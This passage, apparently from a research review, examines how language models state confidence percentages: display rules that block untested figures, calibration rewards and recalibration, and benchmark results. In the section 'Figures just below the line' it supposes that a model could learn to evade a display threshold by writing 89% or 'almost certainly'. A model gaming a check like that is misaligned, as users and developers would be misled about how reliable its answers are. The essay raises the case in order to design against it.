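2. The software looks for a test record that covers the answer. The record gives the date, the model's version, the prompt that produced the figures, the kind of question, the number of tested answers with this figure and the share that were right. It also names who marked the answers, describes how the testers kept the questions out of the training data, and counts any values that the software had filled in itself.
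3. If the record is current, fits the question and puts the share of right answers within a margin that the developer fixed beforehand, the user sees the figure, a sentence about the test and a link to the record.
4. If the record is missing, out of date or at odds with the figure, the user sees the answer without a figure. The assistant may name a reason for doubt or something to check, but it may not substitute a phrase such as "almost certainly". A user who asks how sure it is learns that no test supports a figure for this kind of question.
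5. A named employee outside the sales department may override step 4 for a limited period and must record the reason. The figure then carries the label "untested". Neither the model nor a user's prompt can trigger an override.

Suppose the model gives the date of a public work as "1932 (95% confident)". In the test record for such dates, 566 of the 600 answers labelled 95% were right, which is within the developer's two-point margin. The user would see "1932 (95% confident). In a test on similar questions, 94% of answers with this figure were right." If only 480 had been right, the software would withhold the 95% figure. The developer could choose to show 80% instead, but that is recalibration and needs a separate justification.

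Step 1 keeps the hidden figures because the developer needs them to build the records that step 2 requires. A tester can mark a sample of stored answers on a topic and start showing the figures for that topic if they match how often the answers are correct.

The override is the step most open to abuse, and the precedents offer little guidance on it. The Department of Justice lets examiners use phrases like "reasonable scientific certainty" when a judge or the law requires it, but its rule on numerical probabilities has no such exception. A company might reasonably go without an override too. One argument for keeping it is that an untested estimate could be better than none in an emergency, such as when doctors face a new disease for which nobody has yet built a test.

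OpenAI's objection to withholding information that would change a user's understanding partly applies to step 4. But telling users that no test supports a figure also informs them, and is probably more useful than showing them a number the model would have written anyway.

### Fewer figures

Blocking reduces the number of answers shown with a figure. Suppose an assistant gives high figures to 1,000 answers, and records exist for 300 of them. Of those 300, 95% are right, and of the other 700, 80% are right. The rule cuts the number of wrong answers shown with a high figure from 155 to 15, but it also removes the figures from 560 right answers. Users still get those answers and lose only the figures, which in this case overstated the system's accuracy. If the 700 had been right 95% of the time, the rule would have hidden 700 accurate figures, and nobody could have known without records for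 those answers.

Users will lose more figures on some subjects than on others. Records are easiest to build for questions with settled answers that someone can mark with little effort, such as capitals and arithmetic. They are hardest to build for unusual symptoms, recent events and forecasts, where users may most want to know how far to trust an answer. Supporters of blocking have only a partial reply, which is that nobody knows whether the missing figures would have been accurate.

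Solatorio's protocol has a similar trade-off, since a stricter policy makes the mark more trustworthy but fewer numbers receive it. He proves that any number that passes a strict policy also passes a looser one, so tightening the policy can never add a false match. Likewise, if a stricter rule for confidence figures only adds conditions, it can't increase the number of overstated figures on the screen.

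A stricter rule can still raise the share of overstated figures among those users see. Suppose users see 300 figures, of which 30 are overstated. The developer then requires a test from the past month, and 100 figures remain, 20 of them overstated. The share of overstated figures has doubled from 10% to 20%. An extra condition lowers this share only if it removes a larger proportion of the overstated figures than of the others, which a developer can check on the stored figures. How strict to be also depends on the stakes. A margin of five points might be acceptable for film release dates but far too wide for drug doses.

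### A mark that users trust too much

Solatorio warns that users may take a badge on a number as a guarantee that the whole answer is correct. The risk is greater with confidence figures, because users naturally read "95%, verified" to mean that someone has verified the answer. Even when the figures are perfectly calibrated, one in twenty such answers is wrong.

Successful blocking could make this problem worse. Once users learn that figures appear only after a check, they have good reason to trust the ones they see, but may trust them more than the test supports. Step 3 therefore uses a sentence about the test instead of a badge, though whether people would read it is an open question. Solatorio's claim that a missing mark conveys caution is also untested, because he leaves the study of how users respond to marks for future work. Anyone who doubts that wording can solve the problem has a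 reason to go back to showing no figures at all.

### Figures just below the line

If the rule applied only from 90% upwards, a model could learn, without anyone intending it, to write 89%, which looks almost the same to users. Suppose a developer trains the model on users' ratings, and users prefer answers that come with a figure. An answer labelled 89% would then earn better ratings than the same answer with its 90% removed, so training would push the figures down to 89%.

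Training can change the confidence figures a model writes. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, trained the small model Gemma 3 4B on 2,000 trivia questions. Each question had a target figure, set in steps from 5% to 95%, that depended on how many of ten attempts the model had got right. Before training, the model gave a near-maximum figure on 97.7% of test answers. Afterwards, it wrote 5% on 494 of 1,000 answers and 95% on 498, with almost nothing in between.

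The screen's verdict improved from Invalid to Indeterminate, but only 77.1% of the answers labelled 95% were right, so a display rule with any reasonable margin would still withhold the 95% figure. This exploratory result comes from one model, whose training had nothing to do with evading a rule. Still, the result suggests that a model can settle on the few figures its training favours.

The remedy is to apply the rule to every figure, as step 1 does, so that 89% needs its own record. The record also has to lapse whenever the developer retrains the model, because retraining could shift the model's weaker answers to whichever figure has a good record. This is a heavy burden, since each update takes coverage back to zero until someone repeats the tests.

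A model under the same pressure could also drop numbers and write "almost certainly". Step 4 forbids that, but software can detect a percentage far more reliably than a confident tone, so this part of the rule depends largely on the model's compliance.

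## The case for making the model's own figure accurate

Blocking hides an inaccurate confidence figure but leaves the model just as likely to write one. Some researchers would rather make the figure accurate. If the answers an assistant gave with 95% confidence were right 95 times in 100, a blocking rule would have little to remove. A more accurate figure could also help the assistant decide when to begin an answer with "I think". Developers can either train the model to write better figures or correct its figures afterwards.

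### Why ordinary training leaves the figure wrong

Developers often use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason. The model attempts many questions, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Usually a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. The stated confidence has no effect on the score, so "1932 (95% confident)" and "1932 (40% confident)" score the same.

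In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured the result on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two different passages. They removed one or both passages from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked information it needed to answer.

Ordinary training raised the model's accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was still 0.37 and its AUROC was 0.50. A model that stated 100% confidence in every answer would have had the same ECE and AUROC. On six other sets of questions, the trained model was right 53.9% of the time and had an ECE of 0.46, which is also what constant 100% confidence would produce.

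Training on human ratings can make overconfidence worse. Developers ask people to compare responses, train a second model (the reward model) to predict their preferences, and use its scores to train the assistant. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models give higher scores to high-confidence responses regardless of quality. The human raters may also prefer confident responses, but a bias in the reward model doesn't prove that they do.

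Models trained on human ratings can still write useful confidence figures. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude on three sets of questions. The figures the models wrote were typically better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with half the expected calibration error. That was some reason to work on the written figures, although they could still be far from accurate.

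### A reward for honest figures

Damani and colleagues subtract a Brier penalty from the usual reward, a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). With $p$ for the stated confidence and $y$ for the outcome, as before, the reward is

$$R = y - (p - y)^2.$$

A right answer labelled 95% confident scores 0.9975. A wrong answer scores −0.9025 if labelled 95% confident and −0.0025 if labelled 5%.

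Let $q$ be the true chance that the answer is right. The first term then averages $q$, and the penalty averages $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, so the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = q - (p-q)^2 - q(1-q) = q^2 - (p-q)^2.$$

The model's average score is highest when its stated confidence $p$ equals $q$, the answer's chance of being right. The average score is then $q^2$, which grows with $q$, so the model also scores more by giving the answer that is more likely to be right. With accurate stated confidence, an answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.64 on average, and one with a 30% chance scores 0.09.

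The reward for being right is essential because, if the penalty for poor calibration were the whole reward, a model could answer every question with nonsense, label it 0% and get a perfect score. Damani and colleagues warn that rewarding calibration alone encourages this.

Replacing the Brier penalty with a logarithmic one of equal weight would bring the problem back, because nonsense labelled 0% would score higher than any honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. For example, an honest answer with an even chance of being right would earn $0.5 - 0.69$, or −0.19, while the nonsense would earn zero.

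The Brier score gives only a small penalty for overstating a high figure, and this reward therefore does too. As a result, training does little to correct the figures users are most likely to rely on.

### Results of training with the new reward

Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with ordinary training and with a separate classifier, a second model of the same size that they trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

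| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on HotpotQA | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy, six other sets | ECE, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Ordinary training plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one point and reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.37 to 0.03. It did less to help the model distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but a model that stated 62% confidence in every answer would have scored about 0.24. Most of the improvement in the Brier score therefore came from lowering the model's stated confidence to the right average level.

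A second experiment used 15,000 mathematics problems for training. The ECE on mathematics was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with ordinary training, and accuracy was nearly equal. On other subjects, the ECE was 0.25 with RLCR and 0.49 with ordinary training.

RLCR also has the model write a short analysis of its doubts before it gives a figure. Asking the ordinarily trained model for the same analysis only reduced its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis, so the reward seems to matter much more than the prompt.

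A model can have a low ECE and still use a coarse scale for high confidence. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained their own RLCR models for comparison, and the one they examined wrote only multiples of 10%. Such a model can give only two high figures, 90% and 100%, so it can't express the difference between one error in ten and one in twenty.

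### A penalty that depends on a threshold

A developer can also train the estimate without asking for a figure at all. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. With $t = 0.9$ the penalty is 9, so one wrong answer cancels nine right ones. The expected score for answering is

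$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $q$ is above $t$. A model that wants a high score should therefore answer when its chance of being right is over 90% and otherwise say that it doesn't know.

Kalai and colleagues intend this scoring for the mainstream tests that developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten tests they reviewed grade answers simply as right or wrong. Stating the threshold in the question tells the model how cautious to be. Testers can then vary the threshold and check whether the model's accuracy on the questions it answers rises with it.

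With this approach, there is no percentage for a display rule to block. But a product that runs its model at a 90% threshold still implies that the answers are right nine times in ten, and someone has to test that claim.

The threshold penalty and the RLCR reward are closely related, as He and colleagues show. Multiply the threshold scores by $1-t$, so that a right answer earns $1-t$ and a wrong one costs $t$. A model that states confidence $p$ should answer at every threshold up to $p$. Adding up its scores over those thresholds and doubling the total gives

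$$2\int_0^p (y-t)\,dt = 2py - p^2 = y - (p-y)^2,$$

where the last step uses the fact that $y$ is 0 or 1. Rewarding an accurate figure thus amounts to setting every threshold at once.

An earlier attempt to train one model on many thresholds failed because the model made about as many errors at every threshold. Much of the failure, according to He and colleagues, comes from a common training algorithm. The model answers each question several times, and the algorithm scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's own reward and dividing by the group's spread. If four answers are right and four are wrong, the right ones score +1 and the wrong ones −1 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, so the division cancels the penalty that was meant to teach the model caution.

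He and colleagues dropped the division and gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds, which would otherwise have dominated training. They then tested Qwen3-4B on eight benchmarks. As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to respond to the threshold, but at the 90% setting its accuracy was still about nine points below it.

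### Correcting the figure from outside

Recalibration needs no further training of the model. The developer collects marked answers, groups them by the figure the model wrote, and replaces each figure with the share of that group that was right. The small Gemma model that Cacioli trained makes a simple example, because it wrote only two figures on almost all of 1,000 trivia questions:

| Figure the model wrote | Answers | Share right | Figure to show |
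|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 498 | 77.1% | 77% |
| 5% | 494 | 22.3% | 22% |

On these 992 answers, the replacement lowers the Brier score from about 0.206 to 0.175. It doesn't change the AUROC, because the answers stay in the same order. The developer would still have to test the new figures on fresh questions, since figures fitted to a set of answers always look well calibrated on that set.

Recalibration shows the user 77% where a blocking rule would show nothing, which is more informative and gives the user good reason to double-check. Users then see no high figures from this model, which is the correct outcome.

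Recalibration can't separate right answers from wrong ones if the model's stated confidence doesn't already do so. A model that writes 100% on everything would get the same corrected figure for every answer. The correction also applies only to the kind of questions on which the developer measured it. When Cacioli gave the same Gemma model multiple-choice exam questions, its AUROC was 0.616, against 0.774 on trivia, so the trivia table would probably mislead users on exam questions.

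### Teaching a model how often it gets a question right

Cacioli set the Gemma model's training targets by counting how many of ten attempts at a question were right. This count is a better target than a single result.

Cacioli preregistered the experiment by filing the plan before collecting the results. As planned, Cacioli kept only questions on which the model's most frequent answer was right, to avoid teaching it wrong answers. That left 1,107 of 2,000 questions, nearly all with high targets, so the model learned to write high figures. The share of near-maximum figures rose from 97.7% to 98.4%, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The plan's rules required Cacioli to stop after this result.

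Cacioli then put the discarded questions back, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same targets, shuffled among the questions, scored 0.501, so the gain came from matching targets to questions. Accuracy on trivia still dropped to 49.7%.

This rescue is weaker evidence than the failure, because Cacioli devised it after seeing the results. It does support the view that a model can't learn when to write a low figure from examples that are nearly all high. It also explains why the model ended up with two figures, since it had got either all ten answers right or none on about 85% of the training questions.

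*From Sampling to Cognition* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same count but adjusts it for how much the wrong answers vary. If seven of ten answers are right and the other three are the same wrong answer, its method, COGALIGN, sets the target at 70%. If those three all differ, the target rises to about 74%, on the theory that scattered errors compete less with the right answer.

The adjustment is odder when every answer is wrong. The target is 0% if the model gives ten different wrong answers, but 25% if it gives the same wrong answer ten times. Li and colleagues want the figure to reflect how consistently the model gives an answer, but a higher figure for a repeated mistake doesn't help a user who wants to know how likely the answer is to be right.

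COGALIGN still worked better than the plain count in tests by Li and colleagues, who trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on two sets of general-knowledge and common-sense questions. On new questions from those sets, Llama's ECE fell from 0.265 to 0.075 and Mistral's from 0.273 to 0.078. With the plain count as the target, ECE was 0.102 for Llama and 0.148 for Mistral. Li and colleagues also tried the kind of corrected reward model that Leng and colleagues propose, and ECE was 0.268 for Llama and 0.187 for Mistral.

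COGALIGN models remained overconfident on questions they couldn't answer. Li and colleagues selected questions that a model had always got wrong, with widely varying answers. The average stated confidence on these fell from 9.3 out of 10 to 5.4, which still implies about an even chance of being right.

### Models that almost never write a low figure

Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence figures that the model produces. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined the figures that three reasoning models gave before any calibration training. Fewer than 5% of the figures were below 50%, and even wrong answers mostly came with high ones. If a model gives 95% on all eight attempts at a hard question, training has no lower figure to reward.

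Wang and colleagues make this precise. Let $\pi_i$ be the chance that the model writes figure $i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for writing it, and $J$ the model's average reward. The push that training gives to that figure is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J),$$

where $\eta_i$ is the model's internal score for the figure. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model writes 95% on 99 attempts in 100 and 30% on the other one. The push towards 30% is then about 25 times weaker than if the model wrote the two figures equally often.

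After RLCR training on mathematics, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The paper reports that discrimination failed to improve during training, although in its final results the average AUROC on mathematics was 0.82 after RLCR, up from 0.72 before.

CalibSFT aims to make the model's stated confidence accurate by training it on worked examples before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer gets a confidence target halfway between the share of answers that were right and its own score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, its right answers are labelled 80% and its wrong ones 30%, so the average is still 60%. The examples include equal numbers at every target level, so the model also practises writing low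 figures. It learns its reasoning only from the right answers.

Adding this step improved ECE and AUROC, on average, for all five reinforcement learning methods that Wang and colleagues tried. With RLCR, the ECE on mathematics fell from 0.145 to 0.086. Accuracy rose slightly. Here, as in Cacioli's failed attempt, the model needed plenty of low targets before it could use low figures sensibly.

### Figures on unfamiliar questions

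The most serious objection to relying on training is that a model calibrated on one kind of question may not be calibrated on another. Damani and colleagues' RLCR model had an ECE of 0.03 on the kind of question it was trained on and 0.21 on other kinds, and they concede that the error on new kinds of question is often still high. Wang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and, with CalibSFT added, its ECE was 0.086 on mathematics and 0.182 on general questions.

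Obscure facts are especially hard. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, which He and colleagues trained to respect thresholds, came close to the required accuracy on most benchmarks. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, it fell short by an average of 37 points, the same as a model with ordinary training. It seems to have declined more questions without getting much better at choosing which ones to answer.

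COGALIGN looks like only a partial exception. On four sets of questions that Li and colleagues hadn't used in training, Llama's ECE was between 0.026 and 0.140, with an average of about 0.066. Its accuracy was about 70% on the training sets and ranged only from 59% to 78% on the new ones, so a model that wrote 70% on every answer would have had the same average error. Some real skill did carry over, because AUROC rose on all four new sets, to between 0.60 and 0.70. On the sports questions, a rival method based on the logarithmic score had about half of COGALIGN's calibration error.

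Those who favour training reply that its results should be compared with the figures users would otherwise see. On unfamiliar questions, the error was 0.21 after RLCR, compared with 0.40 before training and 0.46 after ordinary training, so even partial transfer made the figures much better. It may be possible to reduce the remaining error. CalibSFT cut error from 0.312 to 0.182 on general questions, although the model had practised only on mathematics. A developer could also train on more subjects, or recalibrate the figures separately for each subject.

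The reply is a convincing reason to train models this way, but a much weaker reason to show their high figures untested. With an average error of around 20 points, a model that states 95% could be right only 75% of the time. The two approaches can work together, since a model with more accurate figures would pass more of the tests that a blocking rule requires, and its users would see more figures.

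## Do stated figures follow accuracy?

The three views disagree partly about whether the percentages that models write rise and fall with how often the models are right. If they do, training can build on that relationship, and users lose useful information when a figure is blocked. Otherwise, users lose little. In tests published in 2026, the best models' figures followed accuracy fairly well, but those of some other models, including recent ones, hardly followed it at all.

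### ConfidenceBench

ConfidenceBench, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues published in July 2026, compares 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 200 questions with four options each. One of the researchers wrote the questions without help from a language model, and the team keeps them private so they don't end up in training data. Fifty are about moving objects, such as where a marble ends up when someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over onto a table. Fifty require exact arithmetic, and fifty require a particular word from a well-known book. Only someone who was there could know the answers to the last fifty, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

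Each model answered the whole set three times and had to state a probability from 0 to 100. The prompt defined 100 as complete certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among the four options. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question took the same test once.

The table's last column gives the Brier score that each would have earned by always stating its own overall accuracy.

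| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with a constant figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5 High | 75.8% | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.183 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.091 | 0.131 | 0.201 |
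| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.083 | 0.133 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Low | 74.9% | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.110 | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
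| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview share the best score, 0.103. Gemini was right more often than Opus, and would have scored 0.143 by stating 83% on every answer. Opus's stated figures lowered its score more, from a baseline of 0.182 to 0.103, so they were probably more useful to a user deciding which answers to double-check.

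ffrench-Constant and colleagues instead compare each score with 0.1875, their baseline for random guessing at 25%. Five models did worse than that. This sounds more damning than it is, because the guesser gets credit for admitting ignorance on every question. Claude Opus 4.1 scored slightly worse than the guesser, yet its figures still beat a constant one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite has no such defence. It scored 0.367 where a constant 55% would have given 0.247. Nearly all its figures were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and its accuracy hardly rose with the figure. It was also one of the newest Google models in the test, and the two older Gemini 2.5 models did much better.

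Opus 4.6 erred in the safer direction, as its average stated figure was below its accuracy on all four kinds of question. The test's design may explain part of this. On the unknowable questions, the better models stated 25%, the figure the prompt suggested for a guess, but picked the right option far more than a quarter of the time. Some of the wrong options may have looked less plausible than intended, although the volunteer got only 28% of these questions right.

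Reporting scores to three decimal places makes the ranking look firmer than it is. With 200 questions, the margin of error on an accuracy of 76% is about six points either way, and asking the same questions three times does little to reduce it. The human baseline is one person, and the gap between that person's score and Opus's is smaller than the variation in Opus's scores between runs. Refusals also helped some models. GPT-5 Nano failed to give a usable answer to 18.7% of the questions, and the scoring treated each of these as a random guess at 25%, which is penalized far less than a confident mistake. Most refusals came on the questions about books, where models often cited copyright. The three companies have released newer models since July, whose stated confidence needs separate testing.

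### Hard questions and easy ones

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered test of 11 older models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The gap depends heavily on the mix of questions, because the models were overconfident on hard ones and underconfident on easy ones.

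To vary the difficulty without changing the kind of question, Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval. The prompt gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US Social Security life tables supply the real probability. For a guess of age $k$ and a margin of $r$ years, it is

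$$P = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\, q_i,$$

where $S_i$ is the chance that the person survives to age $i$ and $q_i$ the chance that someone who has reached that age dies at it. Every answer in LifeEval therefore has a known chance of being right, so the researchers could compare each stated figure with the correct one.

With a margin of one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while their real chance of being right was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. The chance of being right rose by 82 percentage points, but stated confidence rose by only 46. Psychologists have found the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. One likely cause is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and moves too little when accuracy changes.

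Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better than ordinary chat models. The five reasoning models stated 53.5% confidence on average for guesses with a 54.2% chance of being right, while the six chat models stated 66.5% for guesses with a 52.8% chance. Some reasoning models may have drawn on prior knowledge of the life tables. A language model that reviewed the responses found strong signs of this in 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses, but in only one of 751 from Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose ECE was still low, at 0.04.

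On the other question sets, even a reasoning model's high figures could mislead. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average figure was above 90% on four of them:

| Questions | Average stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false trivia | 99.4% | 84.9% |
| Logic puzzles from a law school admission test | 98.0% | 96.5% |
| Science trivia | 95.4% | 97.6% |
| Reading comprehension | 92.7% | 98.8% |

This model's accuracy was lower in subjects where its average stated figure was higher, so using those averages to judge which of the four subjects it knew best would have put them in exactly the wrong order. Some of the errors in the first row may come from the answer key, since all five reasoning models scored between 83% and 87% on that set. There are also only 86 logic puzzles. Across all models and questions, higher figures did go with more right answers.

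Some published results on overconfidence are doubtful. Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, report that Kimi K2, a model from Moonshot AI, was 95.7% confident on average but right only 23.3% of the time. On one set of four-option questions it was right 6.6% of the time, far below the 25% expected from random guessing, which suggests that the test software misread its answers. The paper also reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence figures had an average of 99.5 and a standard deviation of 16.1, but numbers between 0 and 100 with that average can't have a standard deviation above about 7. These problems make the Kimi K2 result poor evidence about the model.

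### A few round numbers

Models use few of the figures available when they state their confidence from 0 to 100. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) gave six models exam questions, school mathematics and questions about common misconceptions. Each model's three most common figures accounted for between 78% and 92% of its answers, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible figures. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 for 68.4% of its answers, GPT-5.2 stated 95 for 42.1%, and two Llama 4 models stated 90 most often.

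All six favourite figures were high, and they overstated accuracy by 10 to 29 points. GPT-5.2 was right on 85% of the answers it labelled 95, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 79% of those it labelled 100.

Gemini's result is hard to reconcile with its good score on ConfidenceBench. Its wrong answers labelled 100 would alone add 0.144 to a Brier score, more than its entire ConfidenceBench score of 0.103. The two tests used different questions and prompts, and either difference could matter. Dai and Wang told the models only that the bottom of the scale means no confidence and the top means absolute certainty, whereas the ConfidenceBench prompt also explained 25 and 50.

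There is also some reason to doubt the 79%. It is only one point above Gemini's overall accuracy of 78%, so a reader could learn almost nothing from the label 100. Because over two thirds of the answers carried that label, the AUROC could normally be no higher than about 0.57, but Dai and Wang report 0.79. Both numbers are averages over three sets of questions, which might explain the mismatch if Gemini behaved very differently between sets.

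The models' confidence figures changed with the scale. Every model's figures separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. On a scale from 60 to 100, the figures stayed near the top instead of spreading across the range. If a figure such as "95%" expressed a probability, it would have changed to fit the new endpoints, so the figures seem to come partly from a tendency to write certain numbers.

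Other models also tend to give round figures. In LifeEval, 91.4% of the chat models' figures were multiples of five, compared with 61.1% of the reasoning models' figures. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) found that Qwen3-32B gave only eight different figures when classifying a standard set of short texts, and gave exactly 95% more than half the time.

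Merdjanovska and colleagues use the token probabilities of the figure itself to recover some of the lost detail. For example, if a model is 60% likely to write "95" and 40% likely to write "85", software can report the weighted average, 91. These averages ranked answers better than the written figures alone and needed no extra computation, but the method requires access to the token probabilities.

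### The same answer, measured differently

Researchers often judge a model's written confidence figures by comparing them with its token probabilities, and the result can reverse when the method changes. Kim and Kang compared the two for five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, or 20 pairings of model and question set, and changed only the text before each answer.

When token probabilities were measured after a bare question, their AUROC averaged 0.568, well below the written figures' 0.702. When they were measured after the prompt that had produced the answers, their average rose to 0.757, above the written figures. The gap in ECE between the two measures averaged 0.304 after a bare question, and changing the preceding text moved it by 0.287 on average. In 8 of the 20 pairings, the change reversed which measure had the lower ECE by more than chance would explain.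 Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction. A finding that written figures beat token probabilities, such as Tian and colleagues', may therefore hold for one prompt but not another.

Kim and Kang also supplied answers for the models to rate. On average, the models gave the correct answer from the answer key only 5.6 points more confidence than another model's plausible wrong answer to the same question. The wrong answer got the higher figure in 22% of these pairs, and the two figures were equal in 46%. When a trivia answer had several accepted forms, the main form got 11.4 points more confidence than the first listed alternative, though both were right. The models gave absurd answers, such as the right answer to a different question, only 18% confidence on average. Otherwise, these small models seem to have based their figures more on the question than on the answer.

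A model's stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) presented each option from four-option exam questions in a conversation in two ways, once as the model's own reply and once as part of the user's message. They then asked the model how confident it was in that answer.

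Across six open models, the stated percentage was 18.1 points higher on average when the answer appeared as the model's own. The increase ranged from 1.5 points for the largest Llama model to 35.4 for the larger of two Qwen3 models. On a scale of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", the average increase was 26.8 points, which seems to be the source of the paper's headline figure of "up to 26%". For GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study, the percentage increase was 11.2 points.

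Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. When the options appeared as the model's own answers, the average total was between 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. When they appeared as the user's answers, the total was between 135% and 243% on average.

The wording may explain part of the difference, because one version of the percentage question asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". This hardly matters for an ordinary user, since the higher figure occurs when an assistant rates its own reply.

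Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence figure. Their main test probably overstates the benefit. Three quarters of the options in that test are wrong, so almost anything that lowers confidence will improve calibration. On easy questions, where many models already understate their accuracy, the method could make calibration worse. Still, it also reduced ECE, though by less, on school mathematics and on exam questions without listed options.

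Stated confidence differed widely between models on one of the sets that Michael and colleagues used. The models rated answers that the prompt described as their own earlier work, although about half were deliberately false. Claude Sonnet 4 stated 95.7% confidence on average, while OpenAI's o3 stated 53.8%, close to the 52.1% of answers that were right.

### Accuracy and confidence inside the model

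A model may be overconfident because it has no information about its chances of being right, or because it has that information but doesn't use it when it writes a figure. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found evidence for the second explanation in three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which researchers can treat as points in a space with thousands of dimensions. Miao and Ungar had the models answer each question 50 times and looked for a direction in this space along which the activations predict how often the model is right. They then asked the models to rate their chances without solving the problem, and looked for a direction that predicts the stated figure.

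Both searches succeeded. In Qwen2.5-7B, one direction explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions, and the other up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence. But the two directions had almost nothing in common. For directions $u$ and $v$, the usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

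which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. It stayed below 0.04 at every layer of the model. That corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees, roughly what two randomly chosen directions would show in a space this large.

The relationship was worse when the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution. Using a second method of finding the directions, Miao and Ungar measured a cosine of up to 0.26 when the model only rated its chances, and as low as −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem. The negative value means that internal activity associated with high confidence pointed away from activity associated with being right. They call the effect "reasoning contamination", but the name may be misleading, because the prompt asks for the rating first and they took the activations before the model had written anything.

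Miao and Ungar then changed the stated figures directly by adding a multiple of a confidence direction to the activations:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v,$$

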